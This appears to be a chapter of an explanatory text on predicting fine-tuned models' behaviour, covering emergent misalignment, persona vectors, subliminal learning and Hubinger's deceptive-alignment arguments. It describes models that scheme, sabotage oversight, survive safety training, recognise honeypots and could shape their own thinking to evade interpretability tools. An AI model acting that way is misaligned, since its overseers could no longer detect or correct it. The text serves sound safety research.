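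Chen and colleagues showed that the choice of measure can matter. The texts they selected were less effective at strengthening an induction head when they measured only whether the head attended to the right place, and not whether it helped the model output the right token.

The refusal policy has a clearer fault. In five of six versions, the feature with the largest weight in favour of refusal was a weak detector of ordinary requests for information, and in the data it was more active when the model was less likely to refuse. Habibi and colleagues explain that the weight corrects for other features in the sum. An analyst who traced it to training examples could easily conclude that those examples had taught the model to refuse ordinary questions.

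Retraining can expose such errors if the experimenter judges the new model by a different measure from the one used to select the data. Kowal and colleagues used activations to select examples and judged the retrained models by their answers. Chen and colleagues also silenced the induction head in their retrained models and recorded how much the correct token's score fell. This test ranked the altered models in the same order as the head's attention did.

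## Can internal measurements predict what fine-tuning will do to a model?

Internal measurements can show that fine-tuning has pushed a model towards bad behaviour, sometimes while ordinary tests still find nothing wrong. Predicting this before fine-tuning is harder. Measurements made in advance can identify suspicious data, but they are worse at predicting how badly a model will behave after training on it.

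### Narrow faults and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Someone who read the training code would have had little reason to expect this.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other kinds of data. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on each set, they asked it 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user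 needed money quickly. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for people who screen data by reading it, because subtle errors are harder to spot.

The effect is also hard to predict because it doesn't always occur. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared two models with their fine-tuned versions, 121 of one and 92 of the other, whose training tasks were not necessarily harmful. In many categories of misbehaviour, the fine-tuned versions differed from one another by more than the average change, so the average is little help in predicting how much the next version will change.

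### Comparing features before and after

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer, which gave them a dictionary of 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the models with each feature, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. They checked whether adding it made the original model misaligned and whether subtracting it made the misaligned models behave. They limited the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.
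4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the features with the largest effects.

This left ten features. The one with the strongest effect, which they named the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

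Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by strengthening a character who gives such advice, and that character also behaves badly elsewhere. Two later studies support this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering with a single one produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They traced the features to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before any misaligned version of the model existed, and tested them against matched random directions.

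### An early warning, or a false alarm?

The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the OpenAI study from every aligned one. The researchers had used nine of the same misaligned models to choose their features, so this is weaker evidence than the same result on new models would be.

A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems provides a better test. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, yet the feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

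Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect training data in different proportions. The feature became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the data was incorrect, but misaligned answers did not appear until that share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The researchers present the increased activity as a possible early warning. It is useful to a developer who is about to add more data from the same source, but it could be a false alarm for the model trained on 5 per cent incorrect data, which passed the test. Many more test questions would be needed to find out whether that model misbehaves rarely or never.

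Either way, the developer must fine-tune the model before taking the measurement. The measurement is still useful because the misalignment is easy to repair. In one model, 35 training steps on correct code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1 per cent.

The researchers also knew what misbehaviour to look for and could trigger it easily. To see how much this had helped, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 whose activation had risen most, few enough for a person to inspect. But they had no comparable way to do the steering step without knowing the misbehaviour in advance.

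### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025) moved the measurement to before the fine-tuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a description in words of a character trait, such as flattery. The method has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to show the trait, then prompt it to avoid the trait, and record its activations in both cases. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages:

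v = mean(a with the trait) − mean(a without the trait)

2. Take a training example with prompt x and answer y. Run it through the model as it is before fine-tuning, and record the activations a(x, y).
3. Let the model write its own answer, y′, to the same prompt, and record a(x, y′).
4. Calculate the projection difference, which measures how much further the training answer lies along v than the model's own answer:

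PD(x, y) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The average over a dataset indicates how strongly the data would push the model towards the trait.

Suppose the water company wants to fine-tune a chatbot on its staff's replies to complaints, and worries that this will teach the chatbot to flatter people. To keep the numbers small, suppose its activations have only two dimensions. They average (4, 5) when the chatbot flatters and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

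| Complaint | Staff's reply | Projection | Chatbot's own reply | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (5, 4) | 6.2 | 0.8 |

Both staff replies are equally flattering, but the chatbot would have flattered the second customer anyway, so training on that reply teaches it little. The average difference is 2.9. If earlier fine-tuning runs had shown that flattery rises by about 8 points for each unit of difference, the company would forecast a rise of about 23 points.

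Barez and colleagues report that personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the relevant vector, and that projecting the training data onto that vector flags both whole datasets and individual examples. The correlation was measured after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how accurately the training data predicts these changes.

### Why the projection difference should work

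Kowal and colleagues, who used the projection difference to rank training examples, derived it as a rough approximation to an influence function. They started from the formula for the influence I(z) of a training example z, with f = v · a as the quantity of interest. The first approximation ignores the Hessian, which leaves the slopes of f and of the training loss. The chain rule then splits each slope into two parts, one for how the weights affect the activations and one for how the activations affect the result. Write J for the first part and g for the slope of the training loss with respect to the activations:

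I(z) ≈ −vᵀ (J_test J_trainᵀ) g

The bracket describes how a change made by training on one input carries over to another. The second approximation leaves it out, which gives I(z) ≈ −v · g. The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Finally, the method replaces −g with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer.

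Each approximation saves computation, but the second removes the term that describes how training on one kind of input changes behaviour on another. Emergent misalignment is an example of such a change. The missing term may be why the low-compute projection methods did well on biased opinions but were unreliable on wrong sums.

### False statements that look harmless

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested persona vectors on data containing nothing a content filter should reject. They chose 12 facts that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model clearly treated as true, and fine-tuned it on a false version of each. They wrote each falsehood in two ways. The instructed version came from a prompt to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. The immersive version described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences. They removed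 these prompts before training.

The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false dataset, and GPT-4o, when asked to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2 per cent. Both flagged at least 76 per cent of openly dangerous medical and financial advice.

The false data scored higher than matched true data on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two false versions scored about the same, so the scores did not predict that one would harm the model more. The researchers subtracted the score of the matched true data instead of the score of the model's own answers, so this was not quite a test of the projection difference.

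A different internal measurement did better, but only after fine-tuning. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones and used it to measure how strongly each fine-tuned model still represented the original fact as true. Among models that had learned the instructed versions, those that still represented the original fact as true more strongly tended to be more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions after excluding an outlier about Pluto. They suggest that asserting something while still representing it as false causes the misalignment. The immersive story reduces this conflict because the model comes to believe the story.

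In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, with the answers sorted into five grades of wrongness. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 per cent after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less probability the original model gave to the wrong answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on the same set of questions. However, the answers had been sorted using another language model's ratings of how wrong they were, and those ratings might have predicted the outcome just as well without any access to the model being trained.

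### Which questions will go wrong?

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked why a misaligned model answers some questions badly and others well. They recorded the activations of two 32-billion-weight Qwen models on each test question before fine-tuning, using only the question and no answer. They then drew 150 random directions and measured how strongly each question's activations pointed along each one:

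xᵢⱼ = (aᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here aᵢ denotes the activations for question i, and dⱼ is a random direction. The researchers used a regression on these 150 numbers to predict the fine-tuned model's score on each question. It explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in scores on held-out questions. They used 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 ordinary ones, with models they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code.

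The regression in this study uses activations from before fine-tuning, but it also has to learn from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. A developer who has tested the fine-tuned model on some questions could use the regression to estimate its scores on others, but could not use it to decide whether to fine-tune. Barez and colleagues cite the study for a broader claim than it tested, that signals available before fine-tuning predict the resulting model's alignment. Comparing the regression with a predictor that used only the topic and wording of each question would show how much the activations add.

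A second measurement needed only the original model. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of a test question's activations lay within the main directions of the training prompts' activations. After fine-tuning, the activation shifts on questions with more overlap were easier to reconstruct from the shifts on the training prompts. With 128 directions, a fitted curve explained about 84 per cent of the variation in how well the shifts could be reconstructed at a middle layer, compared with 3 per cent for random directions. At the last layer it explained only 26 per cent. The overlap predicts which questions a change will spread to, but not whether the change is harmful, which depends on the training answers.

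Training loss was also informative. When Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule on the financial advice, runs with a lower training loss produced more misaligned models, and the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on the 320 harmful questions. They used one fine-tuning method throughout and ran the activation experiments only on Qwen models, so they call for tests on other model families.

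### Forecasting by reading the data

Anyone who proposes an internal measurement should compare its predictions with those a careful reader could make from the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a forecaster to make such predictions. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. The forecaster estimated the probability that a particular dataset would make a particular failure significantly more common in a particular model.

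When Chen and colleagues simply asked leading language models to make the predictions, the models did badly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers did better by splitting up the task. An AI agent read samples of the data and rated how coherently they pushed towards each failure and how broadly they pushed towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression combined these ratings with how often the failure had appeared in other runs and how often the model already showed it. This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 on 426 cases with new datasets and stronger models than any it had learned from.

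Its probabilities were also fairly accurate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the failure appeared and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster scored 0.134. About 22 per cent of the cases were failures, so someone who always answered 22 per cent would score about 0.17.

The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. When the researchers used the forecaster's signals to remove examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in an open-ended audit. Still, 0.801 is a useful benchmark for internal methods. Computing the projection difference for the same 426 cases would show whether activations contain information that the forecaster misses.

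### Traits hidden in numbers

Reading the fine-tuning data should fail to predict that a model will acquire a trait when the data contain no visible trace of it, as in subliminal learning (Cloud et al., 2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

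*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a simpler version with image classifiers. A teacher network and a student network start with the same weights, and each has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, which also changes its extra outputs because they depend on the same internal layers. The student then learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It gets better at recognising digits even though its training includes no images of them.

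Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀, and the teacher has acquired its trait through a small change Δ. Let J describe how the outputs on the student's training inputs respond to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its first training step is

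step = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student never starts by moving away from the teacher's change, because a square can't be negative. If the two models' outputs differ at all on the training inputs, the student moves partly towards that change. The argument holds even if those inputs are unrelated to the trait.

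For example, suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at zero. Each model's output on a number task is w₁ + w₂, and its preference for cats is w₂. The teacher's w₂ rises to 0.1, which raises its output on the number task to 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, training the student to copy that output raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. The student then matches the teacher on the number task and has half of the teacher's preference for cats.

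*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the first step, close to the shared starting point. If the teacher has moved far from that point, later steps may go in a different direction. The theorem also doesn't cover a student with different starting weights, because the same change to its weights could have quite a different effect.

Schrodi and colleagues later found that the signal in the data lies in divergence tokens, the places where teacher and student would predict different tokens. Nief and colleagues report that leaving these tokens out of the training loss eliminates the effect. According to Barez and colleagues, there are few such tokens, and the transfer depends on the model's early layers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

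### When the trait transfers

Most experiments with open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to add to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, the correction is the product of a 4,000-by-r table and an r-by-4,000 table. With a rank r of 8, the correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

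Nief and colleagues found that the rank strongly affected the transfer. In one experiment, they used a teacher that favoured wolves and fine-tuned the student with Qwen's usual system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". The original model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time.

| Rank | Student names wolves, same system prompt | Student names wolves, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
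| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The preference was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and mostly disappeared without the system prompt. Across their experiments, it also disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that full fine-tuning usually transfers nothing, but they could induce strong transfer with either LoRA or explicit penalties. This suggests that restricting how the weights can change causes the transfer, and that LoRA is only one way to restrict them.

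*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disagrees with both, reporting transfer without LoRA and between models that differ in starting weights, training text, size and architecture. Some of the difference in results may arise because it used base models, which haven't yet been trained to be chatbots. The result is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is enough for some transfer but doesn't rule out transfer without one. Developers therefore can't assume that data from an unrelated model are safe.

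### Would internal measurements catch it?

The trait is clearly detectable in the activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) identified a single direction that the teacher's instruction activates. When the researchers removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they steered the teacher along this direction without the instruction, students acquired the trait. Fine-tuning also gave the student a direction that closely matched the teacher's.

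An analyst who suspected the trait could therefore look for it in the student after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) did something similar with images. Of 56 students trained only on numbers, 53 came to represent unrelated images as closer to their teacher's trait, such as owls or the colour crimson. The shift was about the same whether the teacher loved owls, thought about them or hated them. In text, however, students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65 per cent of answers, compared with only 3 per cent for students of a teacher that hated it. The measurement shows which subject was transferred, but not the student's attitude to it.

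The analyst would also have to measure under the right conditions. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. With a different system prompt, an analyst might see nothing unusual in the answers or the activations.

Catching the trait before fine-tuning looks harder. To find the divergence tokens, a developer needs the teacher with its hidden instruction, which someone who downloads a dataset won't have. A persona vector doesn't require the teacher, but the developer has to think of the trait first, and a standard set of vectors for evil, flattery and dishonesty would miss a love of wolves. Even with the right vector, the projection difference may be close to zero, because the model's activations on the teacher's numbers may be almost the same as on its own. The formula also leaves out how training on one input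 affects the model's behavior on another, which is how subliminal learning works. A full influence calculation, such as Concept Influence, includes this effect and should have a better chance of catching the trait.

These are reasons to expect the projection difference to fail, and researchers could check them with little compute. Before training any student, they could have teachers with and without a trait generate numbers, run both sets through the original model, and see whether the scores differ.

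## Can the two together reveal a hidden objective?

A hidden objective is the hardest property to predict, because a deceptive model behaves well in tests whatever its objective. In 2022 Evan Hubinger argued that finding one would probably require understanding how the model developed, not just inspecting the finished network. People who reason from training alone have reached opposite conclusions about how likely deceptive models are, but examining models' internals could help settle much of this disagreement. Researchers can also practise on models in which they have planted an unwanted behaviour, where interpretability tools have so far helped less than well-organised questioning.

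### Why good behaviour proves little

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk, Hubinger used an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large company and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help. Some want to please the child and will make the business look healthy whether or not it is. Others are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes and will do excellent work until they control it. A trial period won't separate the schemers from the sincere candidates, because a schemer will try to act as a sincere candidate would.

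Hubinger distinguishes this from ordinary dishonesty. A language model may be able to write a piece of code correctly and still reproduce a bug that is common in its training data. It gives a worse answer than it could, but it has no plan to get through training.

By Bayes's rule, a record that both kinds of model would have produced leaves the odds between them unchanged. Testers can try to get a more informative record with a honeypot, a staged situation in which the model seems to have a chance to misbehave unnoticed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and it then behaves well in five honeypots. If a deceptive model recognised half of all honeypots and misbehaved in the rest, it would get through all five only 3 per cent of the time, so her estimate would fall to about 0.3 per cent. If it recognised 99 per cent of them, it would get through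 all five 95 per cent of the time, and her estimate would fall only to 9.6 per cent. She therefore can't interpret the result without knowing how well the model can spot a test.

Hubinger expects honeypots to catch some early deceptive models but to stop working as models become more capable. He also worries that if developers train a caught model not to misbehave in the honeypot, it could become more careful about when to misbehave instead of less deceptive. He thinks this outcome is the more likely one because it takes a smaller change to the network.

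The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* discusses experiments in which researchers deliberately trained language models to be deceptive, and the deception survived safety training. Models that had a hidden trigger and wrote out their reasoning took honeypots less often than models with no trigger. A tester who relied on honeypots alone would have rated the deceptive models as safer.

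In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger concludes that ordinary behavioural tests are reliable only if deceptive models are very unlikely. He thinks they are quite likely, and advises even people who disagree with him not to build regulation around such tests.

### Eight levels of transparency

Hubinger set out what would be needed instead in a June 2022 forum post, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He distinguishes understanding a trained model by examining it (inspection transparency) from understanding when and why its features emerged (training-process transparency). Training-process transparency already combines the two approaches to prediction, because an analyst has to read the internals of intermediate models and explain what in the data or the objective changed them.

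He also contrasts best-case with worst-case transparency. In the best case, analysts choose a component that they can understand and explain it. In the worst case, they have to answer a question about the whole model. If cat(n) means that neuron n detects cats, the two kinds of claim look like this:

best case: cat(n₈)

worst case: ∃n cat(n)

The second line states that a cat detector exists somewhere in the network. An analyst can prove this with one example, but has to rule out every neuron to disprove it. A safety analyst usually wants to disprove that any part of the model is working towards a hidden objective. Most of the circuits researchers have explained so far are best-case results. The autoencoders missed most of the known features in artificial activations, where nothing was deliberately hidden, so the tools are still far from handling the worst case.

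Hubinger also asks for what he calls robust-to-training transparency. Suppose a tool detects that a model has an objective involving gold coins, and developers then train the model until the tool no longer detects it. The tool is robust if this training removes the objective rather than just hiding it from the tool. Hubinger combines these distinctions into eight levels of transparency, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to achieve.

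| Level | What analysts can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | Explain what a chosen component does |
| 2. Best-case training process | Explain why that component developed |
| 3. Best-case, robust to training | Train a component to have a property without fooling the tool that checks for it |
| 4. Worst-case inspection, model not deceptive | Establish whether a structure exists anywhere in the model |
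| 5. Worst-case training process, model not deceptive | Explain why that structure developed |
| 6. Worst-case, robust to training, model not deceptive | Reliably train the structure out |
| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive model | Detect deception as it develops, even if the model tries to hide it |
| 8. Worst-case, robust to training, deceptive model | Train the deception out |

Hubinger presented this order as his own guess and expected real progress to be less tidy. In 2022 he saw good work at level 1, some at level 2 (his main example was the discovery of induction heads) and essentially none at level 3.

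The tools at levels 4 and 5 work only on models that are not deceptive, so an analyst has to know that a model isn't deceptive before she can trust the results. Level 6 may avoid this problem through what Hubinger calls precursor checking. Developers would look for something a model needs before it can become deceptive, rather than for deception itself, and keep that precursor from forming. His example is planning far ahead. A model that never plans beyond its current task has little reason to pretend to cooperate now for the sake of a later goal.

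Precursor checking fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor. Hubinger notes that even models that plan only a short way ahead might cooperate with their future versions, and so behave as if they planned further. Still, the proposal shows why he would start to think the problem solvable at level 6 rather than level 8, since developers who can reliably prevent deception don't need to be able to cure it.

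### Does an analyst have to see the training?

The list has no level for inspecting a finished deceptive model without knowing its history. Hubinger left it out on purpose because he suspects that the only realistic way to learn worst-case facts about a deceptive model is to understand how training produced it.

His reason is that a capable deceptive model could shape its own thinking to defeat inspection, even without knowing how its thoughts appear in its activations. It might avoid thinking about deception very often, or resolve to behave well until something very strange happens and only then reconsider. Hubinger compares this to fooling a lie detector, which he thinks people could learn to do by reasoning about how it works. The comparison is inexact because researchers can measure a network far more completely than a brain, but a model may have more control over its thoughts than a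 person has. He argues that analysts who understood training well enough could see the model planning its evasion while it was still learning to evade.

A reader objected in the comments that this shows only that understanding the training would be enough, not that it is necessary. The objection is sound, since fully understanding the finished weights would reveal a hidden objective without any knowledge of the training. Another commenter doubted that gradual progress on single components would lead to worst-case knowledge. He suggested looking for parts of a network that affect the rest only through a narrow channel, so that analysts could rule out every other interaction. If that worked, analysts could get worst-case knowledge from the finished weights.

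Hubinger's claim is better understood as being about difficulty, and he gave a stronger reason for that version in the talk two months later. Early in training, a model has only rough goals and no plan to deceive anyone, so analysts can see what it is starting to aim at and correct it. If they wait until training is finished, the model may be working against them. He added that the tools wouldn't have to be impossible to fool, as long as gradient descent never found a way to fool them.

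This seems right, but it depends on deception developing slowly enough for someone to notice. If a developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and the stage in which the model plans without hiding lasts 200 steps, the chance that a checkpoint falls within that stage is only one in five. The analyst would also have to recognise the plan without a finished mechanism to work back from.

The method is also mostly limited to developers, because an outside auditor who has only the final weights can't examine a version of the model from before it had a hidden objective.

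### The argument that training favours deception

If a deceptive model and a well-meaning one would behave identically in training, an analyst can still ask which one training is more likely to produce. This depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead gradient descent to one solution when several fit the data. Hubinger describes an experiment in which a network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. When the experimenters swap the colours, the network classifies by colour, though shape would have fitted the training data just as well.

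He concedes that nobody understands these biases well, so he argues from two different assumptions about them. With high path dependence, small differences early in a training run can lead to very different models. He cites copies of the language model BERT that performed very differently on unfamiliar tests after researchers fine-tuned them on the same data. With low path dependence, similar training runs all reach roughly the same simple solution. His evidence for this includes grokking, because the networks eventually learn the exact rule. He leans slightly towards low path dependence.

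In both cases he assumes that training is varied and difficult enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. He then compares three kinds of model that would all do well, using an analogy by Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about doing whatever is written in it. Blaise Pascal follows it because he is afraid of hell, though he would prefer to be doing mathematics.

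**With high path dependence**, the likely result depends on how easily training can reach each kind of model in small steps that each improve performance. All three kinds of model start with proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the objective. For example, an agent trained to collect a gold coin in a video game may learn only to go right, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge.

To get a model like Jesus, training has to perfect the proxies before the model learns that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because each correction to a proxy helps less than the last, while learning more about the world keeps improving performance. To get a model like Luther, training has to replace the proxies with a pointer, an internal reference to whatever the developers want. The pointer has to be exactly right, because a slightly wrong one lowers performance. Hubinger compares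 this kind of model to a duckling that cares about its mother by following the first thing it sees, which may be a human.

He argues that training can produce a model like Pascal just by extending a proxy into the future, so that the model cares about coins forever instead of only in the current game. A model that understands its training can then work out that it should do what the developers want for now and collect coins later. It immediately uses everything it knows about their wishes. After that, there is no training pressure to correct the proxy, because the model would perform equally well whatever it cared about.

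**With low path dependence**, the route doesn't matter, and the likely result is the simplest model that fits. Hubinger divides a model into what it knows about the world, a way of planning and an objective. Write K for the number of bits needed to specify each part:

K(model) = K(world) + K(planning) + K(objective)

All three kinds of model need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so the comparison comes down to the objective. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a model, then

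P(deceptive) / P(aligned) = 2^[K(aligned objective) − K(deceptive objective)]

A deceptive model can have any simple long-term objective, such as collecting coins. An aligned model's objective has to specify what its developers want, which may take far more bits. If the difference is 10 bits, the odds favor deception by 1,024 to one. Hubinger thinks developers might be able to overcome a 10-bit difference with fairly modest changes to training, but a difference of 10,000 bits would require redesigning training completely. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

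He acknowledges that one bias works against deception. A deceptive model has to work out each time that it should act aligned, so it does more computation than an aligned one. Training that strongly favoured fast models would therefore discourage deception, but he thinks it would also produce models that generalise badly. In the experiment he cites, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

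### Where the argument could fail

Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student working on reinforcement learning, questioned several of these steps in comments on the talk. Extending a goal into the future may not be a small change, because the model first needs an idea of the long term and the ability to plan that far ahead. Some proxies also have no obvious long-term version. For example, "start wrapping up the task" is useful only near the end of a task, and it is unclear what pursuing it forever would mean.

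He also doubted that a model would develop a detailed understanding of the training objective while still acting on crude proxies. Training improves what the model uses, so if its understanding of the objective is getting better, that understanding is probably already guiding its actions. In that case, the model's goal and its understanding would improve together.

His most important objection concerns simplicity. To appear aligned, a deceptive model also needs to represent what its developers want. If that representation is part of its knowledge of the world, an aligned model can have it too, and the aligned model's objective can refer to it. The two objectives would then take about the same number of bits, so the exponent in the formula would be close to zero and simplicity would not make either objective more likely.

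After talking with Hubinger, Kirk later accepted his position on this point, but only for low path dependence and only with regard to simplicity. In Hubinger's view, the simplest model might store very little, perhaps only the laws of physics, and work out everything else while it runs. Its weights would not represent the developers' wishes, so an aligned model would have to store those wishes in full, while a deceptive one could deduce them when needed.

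The language models examined so far don't look much like that picture. They store many human concepts in reusable form, such as the persona features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. If a model already represents what its developers want, Kirk's original objection applies to it again. Future systems may be different, and nobody has measured the bits in either case.

Kirk also suggested treating path dependence as a property of a particular training process, not of AI development in general. The experiments with small language models support this, since the seed seemed to matter most when several rules fitted the data about equally well. If the same is true of deceptive and aligned objectives, an analyst could at most use the recipe to predict how often deception arises, and would need the internals to find out whether a particular model is deceptive.

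### The case that deception is very unlikely

Another contributor to the debate estimates a less than 1 per cent chance that highly capable AI built with roughly current methods would become deceptive by default. He argues that a model needs four things before it can be deceptive: goals, concern for what happens after the current training episode, an understanding of what its developers want, and awareness that it is in training. In his argument, the order in which the model acquires them determines whether it becomes deceptive.

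During its main training on text, he argues, a language model gains nothing by giving up accuracy on one word to do better on a later one, so it has no reason to develop long-term goals. It also gains little from knowing that it is a model in training, since few texts are about its own situation. And each of these is useless for deception without the other. In simplified form, let s be the model's awareness of its situation and g how far ahead its goals reach. If the benefit of deception is proportional to s × g, then

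slope with respect to g ∝ s, and slope with respect to s ∝ g

When both are zero, both slopes are zero, and gradient descent has no reason to increase either.

The weakness of this argument is that either quantity could grow for another reason. Hubinger expects awareness to be useful in its own right, because a model that acts in the world needs to know what it is in order to plan. Once s is above zero, longer-term goals bring a benefit. The critic replies that playing along benefits the model only if its goals reach beyond the end of training, so making them slightly longer-term brings no gain and distracts the model from what it gets rewarded for now. Gradient descent takes small steps and won't cross a stretch where each step makes performance slightly worse.

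His argument about fine-tuning depends on the order in which a model learns. A model that has read a large share of the internet already understands instructions and ethical norms before it has any significant goals. Training then only has to direct it towards concepts it already has. Its understanding may be flawed, but if its goal is to do what it believes its developers want, it has no separate goal to hide. It makes honest mistakes, which training can correct.

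The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hubinger also guessed, without much confidence, that training on text alone would not produce deceptive models, because predicting text is a simple objective. They mainly disagree about fine-tuning, where he expects it to be hard to specify an objective as complicated as human approval through training. The low estimate leaves out models that openly pursue reward and exploit mistakes in how developers measure it, so it doesn't imply that AI systems will be safe.

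One of the premises has since become easier to check. In 2022 Hubinger thought that language models were unaware of being in training. Barez and colleagues report that some current models recognise when someone is testing them. This removes one obstacle to deception, but it is not evidence that these models have long-term goals.

### Counting possible schemers

The researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a more abstract reason for concern in a report on what he calls scheming. A schemer can have almost any goal, because nearly any goal gives it a reason to get through training. But a non-schemer must have one of the relatively few goals that make it behave well for its own sake. If there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers, training might seem more likely to produce a schemer.

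Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their complaint is that it treats all possible goals as equally likely. What matters is the total probability of the schemers, which depends on how likely training is to produce each model m:

P(schemer) = Σ p(m) over schemers / Σ p(m) over all models that fit

Even if there are many possible schemers, their total probability can be very small when each one is very unlikely. Belrose and Pope also argue that the same kind of counting gives false predictions about networks we already understand.

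Assuming that training chooses at random among the rules that fit its data can lead to badly wrong predictions, as the water company's networks show. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label 20 new emails as urgent or routine, and only 21 of them contain at most one mistake. If training chose at random among all the rules that fit the archive, a network would do that well about once in 50,000 attempts. Both networks got 97 per cent of new emails right, so training doesn't choose at random, even though far more rules fail on new data than succeed.

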